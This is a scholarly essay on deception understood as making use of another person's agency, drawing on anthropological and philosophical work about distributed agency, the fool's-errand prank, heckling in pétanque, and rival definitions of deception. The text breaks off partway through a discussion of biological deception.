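# Deception as the Exploitation of Another's Agency

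## What agency is and how it can be shared between people and things

People often deceive others to get them to do something, such as lend money, open a door or vouch for a stranger. In the chapter "Deception as Exploitative Social Agency", the anthropologist Radu Umbres treats deception as a way of achieving a goal through someone else's agency. Agency is the capacity to bring things about through conduct that one can vary and be held accountable for. Many philosophers have placed this capacity inside the individual, but Umbres's description requires the idea that agency has parts, which can be divided among different people, or between people and the things they use. This is called distributed agency.

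*Distributed Agency* (2017), edited by the linguist N. J. Enfield and the linguistic anthropologist Paul Kockelman, includes Umbres's chapter alongside work by anthropologists, biologists, linguists, philosophers, lawyers and economists. The editors name intentionality, causality, flexibility and accountability as the elements of agency. Each contributor takes a particular case and tries to explain how these elements come to be spread across individuals, between people and things, and over space and time. The cases include ants, money, group exercise, the dead, and infrastructure in revolutionary Egypt.

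### Passing the salt

Two people can divide between them the planning of an action, the doing of it and the responsibility for the result. When someone at dinner asks a neighbour to pass the salt, the asker decides what should happen and the neighbour does it. Who is responsible depends on what goes wrong. The neighbour is responsible for knocking over a glass on the way, but if the asker's doctor has forbidden salt, that is the asker's responsibility.

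Rossi and Zinken (2017), in *Social Agency and Grammar*, describe this division with terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who devised them to separate roles that the word "speaker" combines. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they state and whom they commit. When a press officer reads out a statement that an aide drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the aide is the author and the minister is the principal. Rossi and Zinken apply the terms to practical action, where the animator physically carries out the action, the author decides on it, and the principal is responsible for its effects. A request such as "pass the salt" makes the addressee the animator and usually leaves the speaker as author. Rossi and Zinken rightly say that the speaker is only "possibly" the principal, since making a request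 does not settle who is responsible for the effects.

Asking doesn't always settle who will act, either. Italian and Polish have verbs, meaning roughly "it is necessary to", that let a speaker state a need without specifying who should meet it. In one of Rossi and Zinken's recordings, two Italian men, Michele and Remo, are looking for something to pour tea with. Michele takes a ladle from a dirty pot in the sink. Remo says that it would be necessary to wash it, and walks towards the door. "Do you want to do it?" Michele asks. Remo says he has something to do, and Michele washes the ladle. In a Polish recording, the listener volunteers instead. Ilona says that the juice needs seeing to and already has her hand on the jug when her husband Jacek offers to pour, wavers, offers again, and takes over. In both recordings, the role of animator was open until the people present worked out who would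 take it.

Getting a person to do something is different from using a tool, even when the result is the same. Enfield, in *Human agency and the infrastructure for requests*, draws on video of conversation in Lao, the language of Laos, and lists five differences:

- The helper wants to help.
- The asker may have to return the favour later.
- The two may share the goal.
- The helper may refuse, or may comply in some other way than the asker had in mind.
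- Each is accountable to the other, so that either can ask for reasons or give them.

A lie can leave most of this list intact. If a man gets a lift into town by making up a story about a sick child, the driver still wants to help, could refuse, and could ask why, and only the reasons for helping are false.

A request also conveys only what the asker chooses to say. *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency* (Dingemanse, 2017) argues that proposals to connect brains physically, so that people could collaborate without language, overlook what language does in organising joint agency. One of the two features of language it singles out is selectivity. For example, the neighbour at dinner can pass the salt without knowing what it is for.

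### Flexibility and accountability

Enfield divides agency into two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is how free an agent is to choose, design and carry out an action. Accountability is how open the agent is to being praised, blamed or asked for reasons for that action. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* sets out the components of each dimension, and the table shows how they apply to the salt.

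| Dimension | Component | Meaning | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Control | Ability to determine whether some perceptible behaviour occurs | The asker can speak or keep quiet; the neighbour can reach or sit still |
| Flexibility | Composition | Ability to design the behaviour so that it accomplishes something | The asker picks the wording; the neighbour picks a route round the candles |
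| Flexibility | Anticipation, or "subprehension" | Ability to foresee how others will react | The asker expects the neighbour to comply; the neighbour expects a waiting hand |
| Accountability | Evaluation | Others praise or blame the behaviour, and can demand reasons | The cook minds that a guest wants salt before tasting the food |
| Accountability | Entitlement | A right, which the agent or others can invoke, to behave in this way and give reasons for it | A guest may ask for anything on the table |
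| Accountability | Obligation | A duty, which the agent or others can invoke, to behave in this way and give reasons for it | The neighbour should pass the salt or say why not |

A person can easily have one of these components without another. A parent who pays for a window that their child broke answers for behaviour the parent did not control. A prisoner planning an escape composes an action without being entitled to carry it out. Anticipation bears most directly on deception, because someone who can foresee what people will do on hearing a story can get things done by telling it. The hearers still control their own movements and may compose their actions very carefully.

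Much of this analysis goes back to Kockelman's article *Agency* (Kockelman, Agha and colleagues, 2007), published with comments by other scholars, including Enfield. The article starts from Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, in which a sign stands for an object and produces an interpretant, the response of whoever takes the sign up. The request for salt is a sign, the asker's wish is roughly its object, and the neighbour's reaching is its interpretant. Residential agency, in Kockelman's terms, is closest to power and choice. It is the degree to which one can control the expression of a sign, compose the relation between sign and object, and commit to an interpretant. Enfield's control and composition match the first two of these abilities, and his anticipation corresponds to the third, since it also concerns the response. Representational agency is closer to knowledge. It is the degree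 to which one can pick out a topic, characterise it, and reason with the result.

In his comment on the article, Enfield (2007) thought its main achievement was showing that agency is a compound. He compared agency to the grammatical subject. Linguists used to treat the subject as a single thing, until they found from languages unlike English that it is a cluster of properties that can appear in different parts of a clause. Enfield thought agency might work the same way, and he called for ethnographic evidence of societies that distribute its elements differently.

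He also warned against overrating the speaker's freedom. Speakers cannot decide what words mean, and they must phrase things in the usual way or listeners will wonder why they did not. In an experiment by the linguist Russell Tomlin, people watched one fish eat another and described the scene. By steering their visual attention, Tomlin could fully control which fish they made the subject of the sentence. So one person can control part of how another composes an utterance without giving an order or telling a lie.

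In a comment printed after Enfield's, the anthropologist Robert Layton called Kockelman's mapping of the subject unhelpful. Kockelman and colleagues describe agency as graduated, whereas the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn had argued in 2001 that it cannot be measured and that talk of "more" or "less" of it is not useful. Dividing agency into components partly answers her objection. There is no good answer to whether the escaping prisoner has more agency than the guard, but we can say which of them has more control over the door and which has the right to open it.

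### The individualist picture

The rival view assigns each action to the one person whose intention explains it. Donald Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency" is a classic statement of this view. On his account, a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some true description. Someone who empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of the spill because they meant to spill what was in the cup. If the coffee spills because a passer-by jogs their arm, they are not its agent. An action's further results only give us more ways to describe it, so a person who flips a switch, lights up a room and alerts a prowler has done one thing that we can describe in three ways.

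On this picture, there are two actions in the salt example. The asker speaks and the neighbour passes the salt, and the speaking causes the passing by giving the neighbour a reason. The two people don't share any agency. This account is simple and leaves out very little in this case.

The two views differ over accountability. For Davidson, intention and cause determine whether an event is someone's action, and whether others may praise or blame the person is a separate question. Enfield treats accountability as a dimension of agency itself. This is partly a disagreement about what the word "agency" should cover, but it also changes how one describes a person who unwittingly carries out someone else's plan. Suppose a courier delivers a parcel without knowing that it holds stolen goods. An individualist will say that the courier intentionally delivered a parcel and unintentionally moved stolen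 goods, and that the thief acted earlier by handing it over. A proponent of the distributed account will treat the delivery as a single course of action and ask which components came from the courier and which from the thief. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second includes the thief's part in the action throughout the delivery.

Anthropologists also object to the individualist picture. Vorhölter (2024), in *Agency*, uses "voluntarist" for the popular version, in which people are masters of their fate and responsible for the outcomes of their actions. Many countries have built their justice, welfare and health systems around this view. But in the *fono*, a Samoan political assembly, participants ask what a person in a given role ought to do or has promised to do, and mostly avoid guessing at motives. People who hold the voluntarist view don't apply it consistently either. After the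 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans who commented publicly almost never held the two shooters solely responsible. They blamed the parents, the school, gun culture, the media or mental health. An individualist can answer that these examples show how people talk about responsibility, and that people may be wrong. This answer works better as a defence of Davidson's account of action than of the voluntarist's confidence that everyone already accepts the individualist picture.

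People can also share agency with things. Timaite and Castelle suggest comparing a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that an outside company has designed and built. The walker controls and composes every step. An ordinary car adds speed, but the driver still steers. In the self-driving car, much of the control and composition has moved to the machine, and so back to the people who designed it, which is why people argue about who is accountable after a crash. The sociologist Bruno Latour went further and counted anything that makes a difference to what happens, even a hammer or a door closer, as an actor. Monica Casper, another sociologist, objected that crediting things with agency can deflect accountability from people. Enfield's two dimensions allow a position between these views, in which a door closer does a small part of what a porter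 used to do but cannot give reasons for what it does.

Organisations divide agency in another way. In *Agency in State Agencies* (2017), Anya Bernstein follows the steps of bureaucratic activity and finds that agency is individual at some stages and collective at others. She treats accountability as the ascription of responsibility for exercising agency. This requires someone to ascribe the responsibility, a problem that the table of components does not address.

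### Who made the player miss?

Zuckerman (2017), in *Disrupting Agents, Distributing Agency*, directly studied how people ascribe agency during gambling games of pétanque in Luang Prabang, Laos. In pétanque, players throw metal balls at a target. Zuckerman was playing and filming when his teammate, whom he calls Bii, prepared to shoot. A spectator named Can wandered onto the court, threw up his arms and screamed. Bii narrowly missed, glared at him and barked "You!" The crowd laughed, and two onlookers acted out Bii's flinch.

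Nobody present doubted that the scream had spoiled the shot. Zuckerman then watched the recording repeatedly and could not see Bii flinch. The only evidence that the scream had startled Bii was what Bii and the spectators did afterwards. Zuckerman thinks such a loud, well-timed scream probably had some effect, but no one can know whether Bii would have made the shot without it.

Lao players call this kind of heckling *saj jaa*, literally "to apply medicine". A player who is affected by it is "hot-hearted", and one who withstands it is "cool-hearted". Once everybody can see that the player has noticed the heckling, whatever the player does next looks like a reaction to it. Looking at the heckler or answering back suggests that the heckling is working, while ignoring him suggests that it is not.

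In the second game, a player used this. Phuumii, close to defeat, made a good shot and offered his opponent Taa a further bet. "Who do you think you are playing with?" Taa said softly, with his eyes on the balls. Taa then missed and cried "Oh!" to nobody in particular. Phuumii leaned into the space Taa was aiming at, pointed, and lied that knocking the target ball off the court would score five points. Taa did not respond and made his second shot. Walking back, he remarked that he had been scared of hitting the little ball. On Zuckerman's reading, Taa was explaining his earlier miss in a way that gave Phuumii no part in it. His successful shot supported this explanation, since he had made it under the same heckling. Later in the game, a spectator called out that Phuumii had dosed himself.

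Zuckerman concludes from such exchanges that people contest attributions of agency, revise them over time, and make them by degrees. People also attribute agency beyond individuals, as when pétanque players blame slippery balls, stray bottle caps and bad luck. He argues that agency is something people ascribe to one another in interaction, and prefers to read "distributed" more as a verb than as an adjective. Timaite and Castelle apply this ascription view to AI systems. Ascriptions of agency also have consequences outside the game. At the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, the defence presented each rise of King's body on the video as aggression, so that King appeared to be the one in control, and the jury acquitted the officers.

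Two games among men gambling in one town, where players already have a rich vocabulary for agency, are enough to show that people ascribe agency and how they do it, but not that agency is nothing more than ascription. Zuckerman says that we cannot know whether the scream affected the shot, which makes sense only if there is a fact about whether it did. His observation that doing and displaying often coincide better supports the stronger claim that agency is only ascription. A player who looks away from a heckler shows that he is concentrating and also concentrates by looking away, so his display of what is causing his play is part of the cause.

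The ascription view therefore fits accountability more closely than it fits flexibility, because being open to blame depends on other people, while someone can foresee a reaction whether or not anyone notices this ability. If a fraud never comes to light, for example, the victim goes on describing the loss as bad luck or poor judgement, and only the swindler ascribes any of it to the swindler. It would be odd to conclude that the swindler had no agency. A defender of the view can reply that ascriptions remain open to revision if anyone discovers the fraud, but this doesn't help with frauds that no one discovers.

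### Acting together

Taa and Phuumii were opponents, and the salt passed between people who wanted different things from the meal. In other cases people act as "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the examples of walking together, several people painting a house, and a football team running a pass play. The existence of joint action is hardly controversial, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it from people merely doing similar things side by side.

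Michael Bratman looks for the difference in the participants' intentions. Two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it, each intends this to come about through both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. If one is set on red walls and the other on blue, their plans do not yet fit. Their reasons can differ, and one may care about the colour while the other wants to get rid of mildew. Bratman also excludes his "mafia case", in which I intend that we go to New York together and plan to do this by putting you in the boot of my car, because my plan bypasses your intentions. A deceiver's plan, however, usually relies on the dupe's intentions at every step, so most deceptions break the common knowledge condition instead.

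Margaret Gilbert argues that acting together takes more than matching intentions. People who walk together, in her view, have a joint commitment. It arises when each openly expresses readiness to walk as a body, and neither can cancel it alone. If one of them leaves without a word, the other has standing to object. Bratman accepts that obligations usually accompany shared action, but he traces them to ordinary moral principles, such as those about the expectations one has raised in others. Loose gatherings are some evidence against Gilbert's account, since guests at a party drift in and out of conversations and no one is at fault. Her account does better at explaining the resentment people feel when they discover that a partner was never taking part.

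The two accounts can share a working definition of joint action as something two or more people do together, with a shared aim and some commitment to each other. David Schweikard's chapter in *Distributed Agency*, "Cooperation and Social Obligations", discusses these commitments. Enfield and Kockelman placed it first in the volume's last part, "From Cooperation to Deception and Disruption", just before Umbres's chapter on people who profit from such commitments without keeping them.

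## Deception as making use of another person's agency

Enfield and Kockelman put Umbres's chapter between one on cooperation and one on heckling, and deception has something in common with both. A dupe, like a partner in a joint project, chooses to do something for another person. A deceiver, like a heckler, works against the person whose behavior they affect. The word "exploitative" in Umbres's title suggests that the deceiver also takes advantage of the person whose agency they use.

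The idea can be broken down into five conditions. They are a reconstruction, based on the chapter's title, on Enfield's components of agency and on Umbres's writings about practical jokes, and the list and its wording are not his. A deceiver makes use of a dupe's agency when:

1. The deceiver wants a result that depends on something the dupe does.
2. The dupe chooses to do it, for reasons.
3. The deceiver has arranged how the situation looks so that those reasons favour doing it.
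4. The dupe would refuse if they knew about the arrangement.
5. What the dupe does serves the deceiver's end.

Suppose a caller pretends to work for a bank and persuades a pensioner to move her savings to a "safe" account. Only she can get past the bank's security checks, so the caller needs her to act. She believes the caller's story about a hacker and moves the money to protect it. The money goes to the caller, and she would have hung up if she had known who was calling. The fraud depends on her judgement and her skill with online banking, so the caller has not overridden either.

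### The fool's errand

Umbres has studied this use of other people most closely in a practical joke called the fool's errand, in which experienced people send a newcomer to do something absurd. In *Snipe hunters of preys with low epistemic vigilance*, an essay for the website Cognition and Culture, he describes encountering the joke as an apprentice on a building team in a Romanian village. When a workmate broke a wooden plank, the master builder sent him to look for an "acacia electrode" to weld it together. Over drinks one evening, the team convinced a young villager that they would dam one of Romania's largest rivers early the next morning and needed him because he was a good swimmer. Other trades have similar jokes. Mechanics ask for spark plugs for a diesel engine, which has none, and orchestral players tell a colleague to find the "tacet" in their part, which is the instruction to stay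 silent.

Umbres analyses the joke using the example of a master who asks a novice for a left-handed screwdriver. No such tool exists, since an ordinary screwdriver works in either hand.

To get a laugh, the master needs the novice to go round the site asking for the object, not just to hold a false belief about it. In Umbres's analysis, the joke succeeds when the novice asks a second master for help, and a second master who knows the game can keep it going by making a new request. Because the request has to be funny, a skilled prankster picks the most outlandish object that the victim will still believe in. A novice might well go looking for a green hammer, but nobody would laugh much at him for asking. A glass hammer works, while a bicycle carburettor is so obviously absurd that the victim may see through the joke.

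The novice has good reasons to go. He wants to be useful and to please the master, and he thinks the master needs the tool. He doesn't know what a left-handed screwdriver is, but most of the other tools are unfamiliar to him too. Umbres describes him as believing "semi-propositionally" that the master needs one, meaning that he accepts the statement on the master's authority without knowing what part of it means. This is enough for him to act on. He also has to decide for himself where to look and whom to ask.

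Rossi and Zinken distinguish requests that serve the speaker's own goal, such as asking for a glass of water, from those that serve a common goal, such as asking for the cards to deal them to everyone. A novice builder sent on a fool's errand thinks he is helping with the building work, as he would be if the master had asked for a spirit level, but his search serves only the people waiting to laugh at him.

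The master needs to do very little to make the errand look sensible. He acts as if he needs the tool urgently and gives it a technical-sounding name. The novice's ignorance, the unfamiliar jargon and the custom of sending apprentices to fetch things already existed. A deceiver can therefore change how a situation looks without inventing all of it, and one false sentence may be enough if everything around it is true.

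The condition that the dupe would refuse if he knew the truth needs more care. A novice who sees through the request may still go and ask for the screwdriver, to be a good sport. He walks the same route and says the same words as a dupe would, but he is playing along rather than looking for a tool, and he has not been fooled. As Davidson points out, one event can have many descriptions. The condition should apply to the action under the description that moves the dupe, and no one who knew the truth would *look for* a left-handed screwdriver.

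In a harder case, a man tells a donor a false story about a lost train ticket, and the donor gives him ten pounds but would have done so without the story. The man has deceived the donor, but the gift didn't depend on the deception. A defender of the account can say that he did not get the money by deceiving the donor.

Finally, the novice's search serves the master's purpose and contributes nothing to the building. It is less clear what that purpose is, beyond a laugh, or why people in so many trades want the same thing from their newcomers.

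### Why the joke works and why it lasts

Umbres's explanation has two parts. The first is about why novices believe the request. Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have cognitive mechanisms that protect them against misinformation. Umbres argues that the fool's errand exploits a weak point in this protection, because a novice cannot check what an expert tells him about tools and usually has no reason to try. In a later article, *Buckets of steam and left-handed hammers*, he adds that novices mistake the opaque request for teaching.

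That mistake is reasonable on a building site, where hardly anyone explains the vocabulary and apprentices pick it up as they work. Umbres's master, who had learned his trade in Greek, called one butterfly-shaped tool a "petalude", from the Greek for butterflies. At first he pointed to the tool when he asked for it. Nobody else in the village would have understood the word. An apprentice who refused to fetch a petalude without proof that it existed would have been a poor apprentice. Apprentices are usually right to defer to the master, and the left-handed screwdriver prank exploits that deference.

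The joke does not always rely on a boss. In a conference poster, *The fool's errand*, Umbres distinguishes three forms of it:

| | Initiation at work | Tricking visitors | Competitive tricking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Building sites, factories, hospitals, schools, armies | Mostly tourist areas | A Romanian village where Umbres did fieldwork |
| Victim | A new member of the group | A visitor from the city | Any fellow villager |
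| Pranksters' authority | Rank and expertise | Expertise only | None, since villagers don't take orders from one another |
| What they say | An everyday request with one opaque term in it | A short tale about a fantastic animal and how to hunt it | A long story that mixes truth with fiction |
| How stable the joke is | Very: sailors' "mail buoy" goes back over 200 years | The same basic story, adapted to each victim | Each story works only once |
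| Whether victims become pranksters | Yes, when new apprentices replace them | No | Sometimes, depending on ability and circumstances |

The best-known animal is the dahu of the Alps, whose legs are supposedly shorter on the uphill side. Locals take visitors out to hunt it and strand them in the wild.

Umbres finds that pranksters with less authority must do more persuading. This fits the condition that the dupe acts for reasons. A foreman can give a curt order because the apprentice already has a reason to obey. The villagers who recruited the swimmer had to give him one, so they invented a dam and flattered him about his swimming. In *Living with Distrust* (2022), his book about the Romanian village of Sateni, Umbres describes people who would rather take a building apart than share it and see life as a struggle for scarce resources. A prankster among such neighbours cannot count on anyone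 taking his word.

The second part of the explanation is what the pranksters gain. In *Buckets of steam and left-handed hammers*, Umbres argues that insiders coordinate to humiliate newcomers, showing that they know more and stand together. He traces this to evolved capacities for building coalitions. The experts need the novice to act in order to demonstrate their superiority over him. The joke lasts because trades keep recruiting, and former victims play it on the next newcomers, showing that they now belong to the group.

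In the Cognition and Culture essay, Umbres also suggests that a humiliating errand may train novices to tell relevant information from irrelevant, since builders do much of their work without explicit instructions. As possible support, he mentions that the Boy Scouts have made the prank part of their training. A conference abstract, *Pranks as rites of epistemic initiation* (2015), presents the errand as passing on both knowledge and power.

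Umbres observes that the joke gets better with more confederates and witnesses. This is some evidence that its main purpose is display rather than teaching, since a master could teach by playing it in private and explaining it afterwards. The evidence is weak, because people enjoy laughing in company whatever the laughter is for. Reports of the joke from many places are also little guide to trades in which it never caught on. In the Romanian village there was no fixed group of insiders, so men who tricked each other were competing for a reputation for cleverness, not displaying a rank they already had. Umbres's account of why novices fall for the errand is better supported than his account of why experts play it, since an apprentice clearly must take most of the vocabulary on trust.

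The building team also played a joke on Umbres himself that involved no errand. He was the only one on the team who wore protective gear. The master, apparently upset, told him that an old villager called Uncle Toma had asked whether the beautiful houses were the work of the new engineer in the bright orange hard hat. Other team members advised Umbres to stop showing off. He asked around about the gossip and made a fool of himself, because there was no Uncle Toma and everyone in the village knew who did what on the site.

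Nobody had asked Umbres to do anything. In the terms that Rossi and Zinken borrow from Goffman, the novice with the screwdriver is only the animator of an errand that the master authored, but Umbres was both animator and author of his inquiries. The team relied on predicting how an ethnographer anxious about his place in the village would react. All five conditions can hold without a request, as long as the deceiver can predict what the dupe will decide.

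### Benign and exploitive fabrications

Goffman had already described such situations in *Frame Analysis* (1974), a book about how people work out what kind of activity they are in. He defined a "fabrication" as an intentional effort to manage activity so that others form "a false belief about what it is that is actually going on" (quoted in Davis and Gamson 1975). He contrasted this with "keying", in which people model one activity on another and the participants understand that it has become something different. Two actors who fight on stage are keying a fight, while two thieves who stage the same fight in the street so that a third can pick the onlookers' pockets are fabricating one. The good sport who knowingly goes off to find a left-handed screwdriver turns the master's fabrication into a keying of his own.

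Goffman divided fabrications into benign ones, which serve the dupe's interests or at least do not go against them, and exploitive ones, which clearly harm them. His benign examples include leg-pulls, practical jokes and psychology experiments, while confidence tricks are exploitive. In *Frames of Fraud*, Burgard and Schlembach (2013) apply the idea of fabrication to internet fraud, where victims likewise misunderstand the activity they are taking part in.

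Under Goffman's classification, the fool's errand is benign, but Umbres describes it in terms of exploitation and humiliation. Both descriptions can fit, since the novice loses half an hour and some dignity but may gain a place in the group. The joke would be harder to call benign if a team played it every week on someone it never meant to accept.

The two writers also use "exploit" differently. Umbres often uses it to mean roughly making use of a weakness, as a chess player can exploit a badly placed bishop without wronging anyone. In the moral sense, exploiting a person means gaining by taking unfair advantage of them. The five conditions require only that the deceiver makes use of the dupe, not that the dupe loses anything or that the gain is unfair.

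In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience in the early 1960s, participants pressed switches that they believed gave electric shocks to another volunteer, who was actually an actor. Milgram needed them to choose whether to go on, so he arranged the laboratory to make the choice look real. If they had known the truth, they could have pretended to give shocks, but they could not have faced the choice he wanted to study. His research therefore made use of their agency in just the way the conditions describe. Whether he also exploited them in the moral sense depends on further facts, such as what they suffered and what he owed them.

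### Requests, threats and heckling

People can influence what others do without deceiving them. In each case, we can ask whose flexibility produces the result and who is accountable for it.

An honest request uses the helper's flexibility just as a fool's errand does. A novice sent for a spirit level also chooses his route and decides whom to ask. But an honest asker lets the novice decide based on true information. On a fool's errand, if the novice asks what a left-handed screwdriver is for, the master will answer with another lie. The novice still has the right to ask for reasons, which Enfield finds in requests, but he gets nothing useful by asking.

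Deception also shifts accountability. If the master sends the novice to fetch a spirit level that turns out to be in the master's own van, he owes the novice an apology for the wasted trip. If he sends the novice for a left-handed screwdriver, which doesn't exist, onlookers laugh at the novice for his mistake, even though the master planned it, and they judge the master by how well he arranged it.

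A request is harder to distinguish from a deception when the asker leaves something out. Suppose the dinner guest's doctor has forbidden salt, and the guest asks for it without mentioning this to the neighbour, who would have refused if they had known. The guest wants the salt, the neighbour chooses to pass it, and the guest gets it. The only doubtful condition is whether the guest arranged how the situation looks, because the guest only kept quiet. Adding "My doctor says I'm fine now" would clearly meet that condition. Silence might also meet it in some relationships, for example when the neighbour is the guest's nurse and relies on being told such things.

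Coercion takes two forms, physical force and threats. A robber who grabs a cashier's hand and presses her finger to a sensor uses her body but not her agency. A robber who points a gun at her and tells her to open the till does use her agency, because she has to remember the code and type it in, and she has a good reason to do so. A threat resembles a deception in this respect, but a deception has to be hidden from its victim, while a threat works only if she knows about it. The cashier understands the robber's arrangement and complies anyway, so her case doesn't meet the condition that the dupe would refuse if she understood the arrangement.

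This openness also makes it easier to assign responsibility. Anyone watching can see why the cashier opened the till, and few people would blame her. A cashier who pays out on a forged cheque may have to explain herself, because to an observer her action looks like an ordinary payment.

A robber with a toy gun both threatens and deceives. The cashier must know about the threat but not that the gun is a toy. All five conditions hold, which is the right result because the robber gets the money by a trick. Ordinary authority can also combine with deception, though more mildly. The apprentice who hurries off to find the screwdriver may be partly worried about keeping his job, and the prankster benefits from that worry without having to mention it.

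Heckling differs from all of these because the heckler wants the other person's abilities to fail. Zuckerman's examples from pétanque include being loud, standing too close, arguing about the score and telling a player that he will miss, all meant to upset the player's concentration and calm. The heckler uses his own flexibility to reduce that of the player, who doesn't choose to miss and has no reason to.

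A deceiver usually wants a capable dupe. The fraudulent caller does better with a pensioner who can use online banking, and the master builder gets a better joke from a diligent apprentice, who will ask everyone on the site. A heckler, by contrast, does better with a player who is easily upset, so pétanque players study their opponents' "hearts" to find out which kind of heckling will work on them. A deceiver studies people to find out what they will decide to do.

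When a heckled player misses, onlookers have to decide whether the heckler caused the miss, and their answer often depends on how steady they think the player is. Later in the game in which Can screamed at Bii, he screamed again, this time in Bii's face. People said this scream was so intense that it would have affected anyone, whatever the state of his heart, so they attributed the effect to Can. In the pensioner's case, by contrast, the caller's story clearly led her to move the money, and any argument will be about whether she should have believed it.

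A lie can also serve as a heckle. When Phuumii lied to Taa about the scoring, he may have hoped that Taa would believe him and throw differently. In that case he was trying to make use of Taa's judgement, as a deceiver does. But he was also shouting and waving his hand over the balls, and the false rule may have been just another distraction. To tell which, we would need to know whether Phuumii cared if Taa believed him.

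### When the dupe believes but does nothing

A man on a train falsely tells the stranger beside him that he used to be a concert pianist. The stranger believes him, gets off at the next stop and never thinks about it again. Most people would say that the man deceived the stranger. Goffman's definition of fabrication also requires only a false belief. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), in *Deception as a Bridging Concept in the Study of Disinformation*, propose using the concept of deception to link research on disinformation, misinformation and misperceptions, fields in which false beliefs matter even if people never act on them. But the pianist case doesn't meet the five conditions, because the stranger did nothing that the man needed.

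A defender of the conditions might count inaction as something the dupe does. This works for many lies that seem to aim only at belief. A burglar in a borrowed uniform who walks past a security guard wants the guard to stay in his chair, and he does because he sees no reason to get up. But the supposed pianist isn't trying to stop the stranger from doing anything.

Another option is to treat believing itself as the action. The lie relies on the stranger's ability to interpret what the man says and judge whether it is plausible. However, people do not choose their beliefs as they choose to fetch a tool. Someone offered a hundred pounds to believe that you were a pianist couldn't do it just by deciding to. Honest speakers also rely on their listeners to interpret and judge, so on this reading even telling someone the time makes use of their agency, and the notion would lose most of its interest.

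The defender could also point to what the dupe might do later. A spy may spend years building a false reputation before asking anyone for a favour, and the beliefs he plants are useful because of the actions they will eventually produce. This describes the spy well, but it doesn't help with a man who lies to a stranger he knows he will never see again. Perhaps he wants to be admired. Admiration is a response to his story, but the stranger can feel it without doing anything.

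It is better to accept the counterexample and claim only that the conditions describe how people use deception to get things done through others. They need not define deception itself. Cohen (2023) notes in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that writers disagree significantly about what "deception" and "manipulation" mean, but it would take a very good argument to show that the man on the train has deceived nobody, and the account doesn't need one. Even in the fool's errand, the false belief is separate from the use someone makes of it. If the novice believes the left-handed screwdriver exists, promises to look for it after lunch and then forgets, the master has deceived him but got nothing out of it.

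The narrower claim has the drawback of not explaining what all deceptions have in common, but it does show a difference between their victims. When they learn the truth, the stranger on the train only has to correct a belief, while the pensioner also has to come to terms with having moved the money herself.

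## What makes an act deceptive: intention, function or effect

The man who told a stranger on a train that he had been a concert pianist deceived the stranger without using him. His story might count as deception because of his intention, the story's purpose, or just the false belief it produced. Philosophers and biologists have based definitions on each of these, and the definitions lead to different conclusions about three cases.

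- A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* sees the flash of a male of another genus, *Photinus*. She answers with the flash pattern of a *Photinus* female, and when the male comes down to mate, she eats him.
- Pavel and Trofim are on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks where Pavel is going, and Pavel truthfully says Pinsk. He expects Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he is going to Minsk.
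- A market trader pauses and frowns before naming a price. Customers assume that he is working out how little he can afford to take, and they stop haggling. In fact, he asks everyone for the same amount. The pause has become a habit over the years because sales tended to follow it, but he has never noticed it.

### Intending a false belief

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), explains why this is too broad. By this definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light, and many honest speakers are deceivers. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Or suppose she has the date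 wrong and tells him that there is no talk on Friday. Paul ends up with a false belief either way, but many philosophers would say that Steffi misled him without deceiving him.

The traditional definition excludes these accidents and honest mistakes by adding an intention. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something that is false and that one knows or thinks is false. The attempt also has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes does not deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied but has not deceived the interrogators about where the man is.

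In a joke that was reputedly Sigmund Freud's favourite, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, hoping Trofim will disbelieve him and conclude that he is going to Minsk. Trofim sees through the double bluff and calls him a liar. Pavel isn't lying, because he says what he believes, but if Trofim had drawn the wrong conclusion, Pavel would have deceived him by telling the truth.

One amendment to the traditional definition requires the deceiver to produce the evidence on which the other person relies. It rightly excludes a case in which Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, because Ben's own judgement plays no part. Andrew does deceive Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove there are vampires in England and Ben believes it. But under the amendment, he would not deceive Ben by giving him such a book written by someone else. This seems too strict,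 since choosing a misleading book for a credulous friend is also a way of controlling the evidence.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan instead widened the definition to include making people lose true beliefs, preventing people from gaining them, and allowing either to happen. They also dropped the requirement of intention, so their definition depends only on effects. On this definition, Steffi deceives Paul in both versions of the story, and so does anyone who knows the capital of Estonia and doesn't tell him. Mahon objects that ignorance is not the same as error. Having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from mistakenly thinking it is Riga.

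The traditional definition excludes both the firefly and the trader because it requires the deceiver to intend to cause a false belief. The firefly presumably can't form that intention, and the trader doesn't have it. The victim can be any creature capable of having beliefs, so a person can deceive a dog.

### Functions that nobody intended

Biologists routinely describe the firefly's flash as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, look for a definition that includes the flash and still separates deception from error. This is difficult because requiring an intention excludes the firefly, while dropping the requirement lets in honest mistakes. Instead of intention, biologists usually require that the deceiver benefits and the victim loses. Artiga and Paternotte reject this, partly because people tell white lies for the listener's good. They also discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee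 at Arnhem Zoo, who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was around. If the limp kept the rival from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not he lost anything by holding back.

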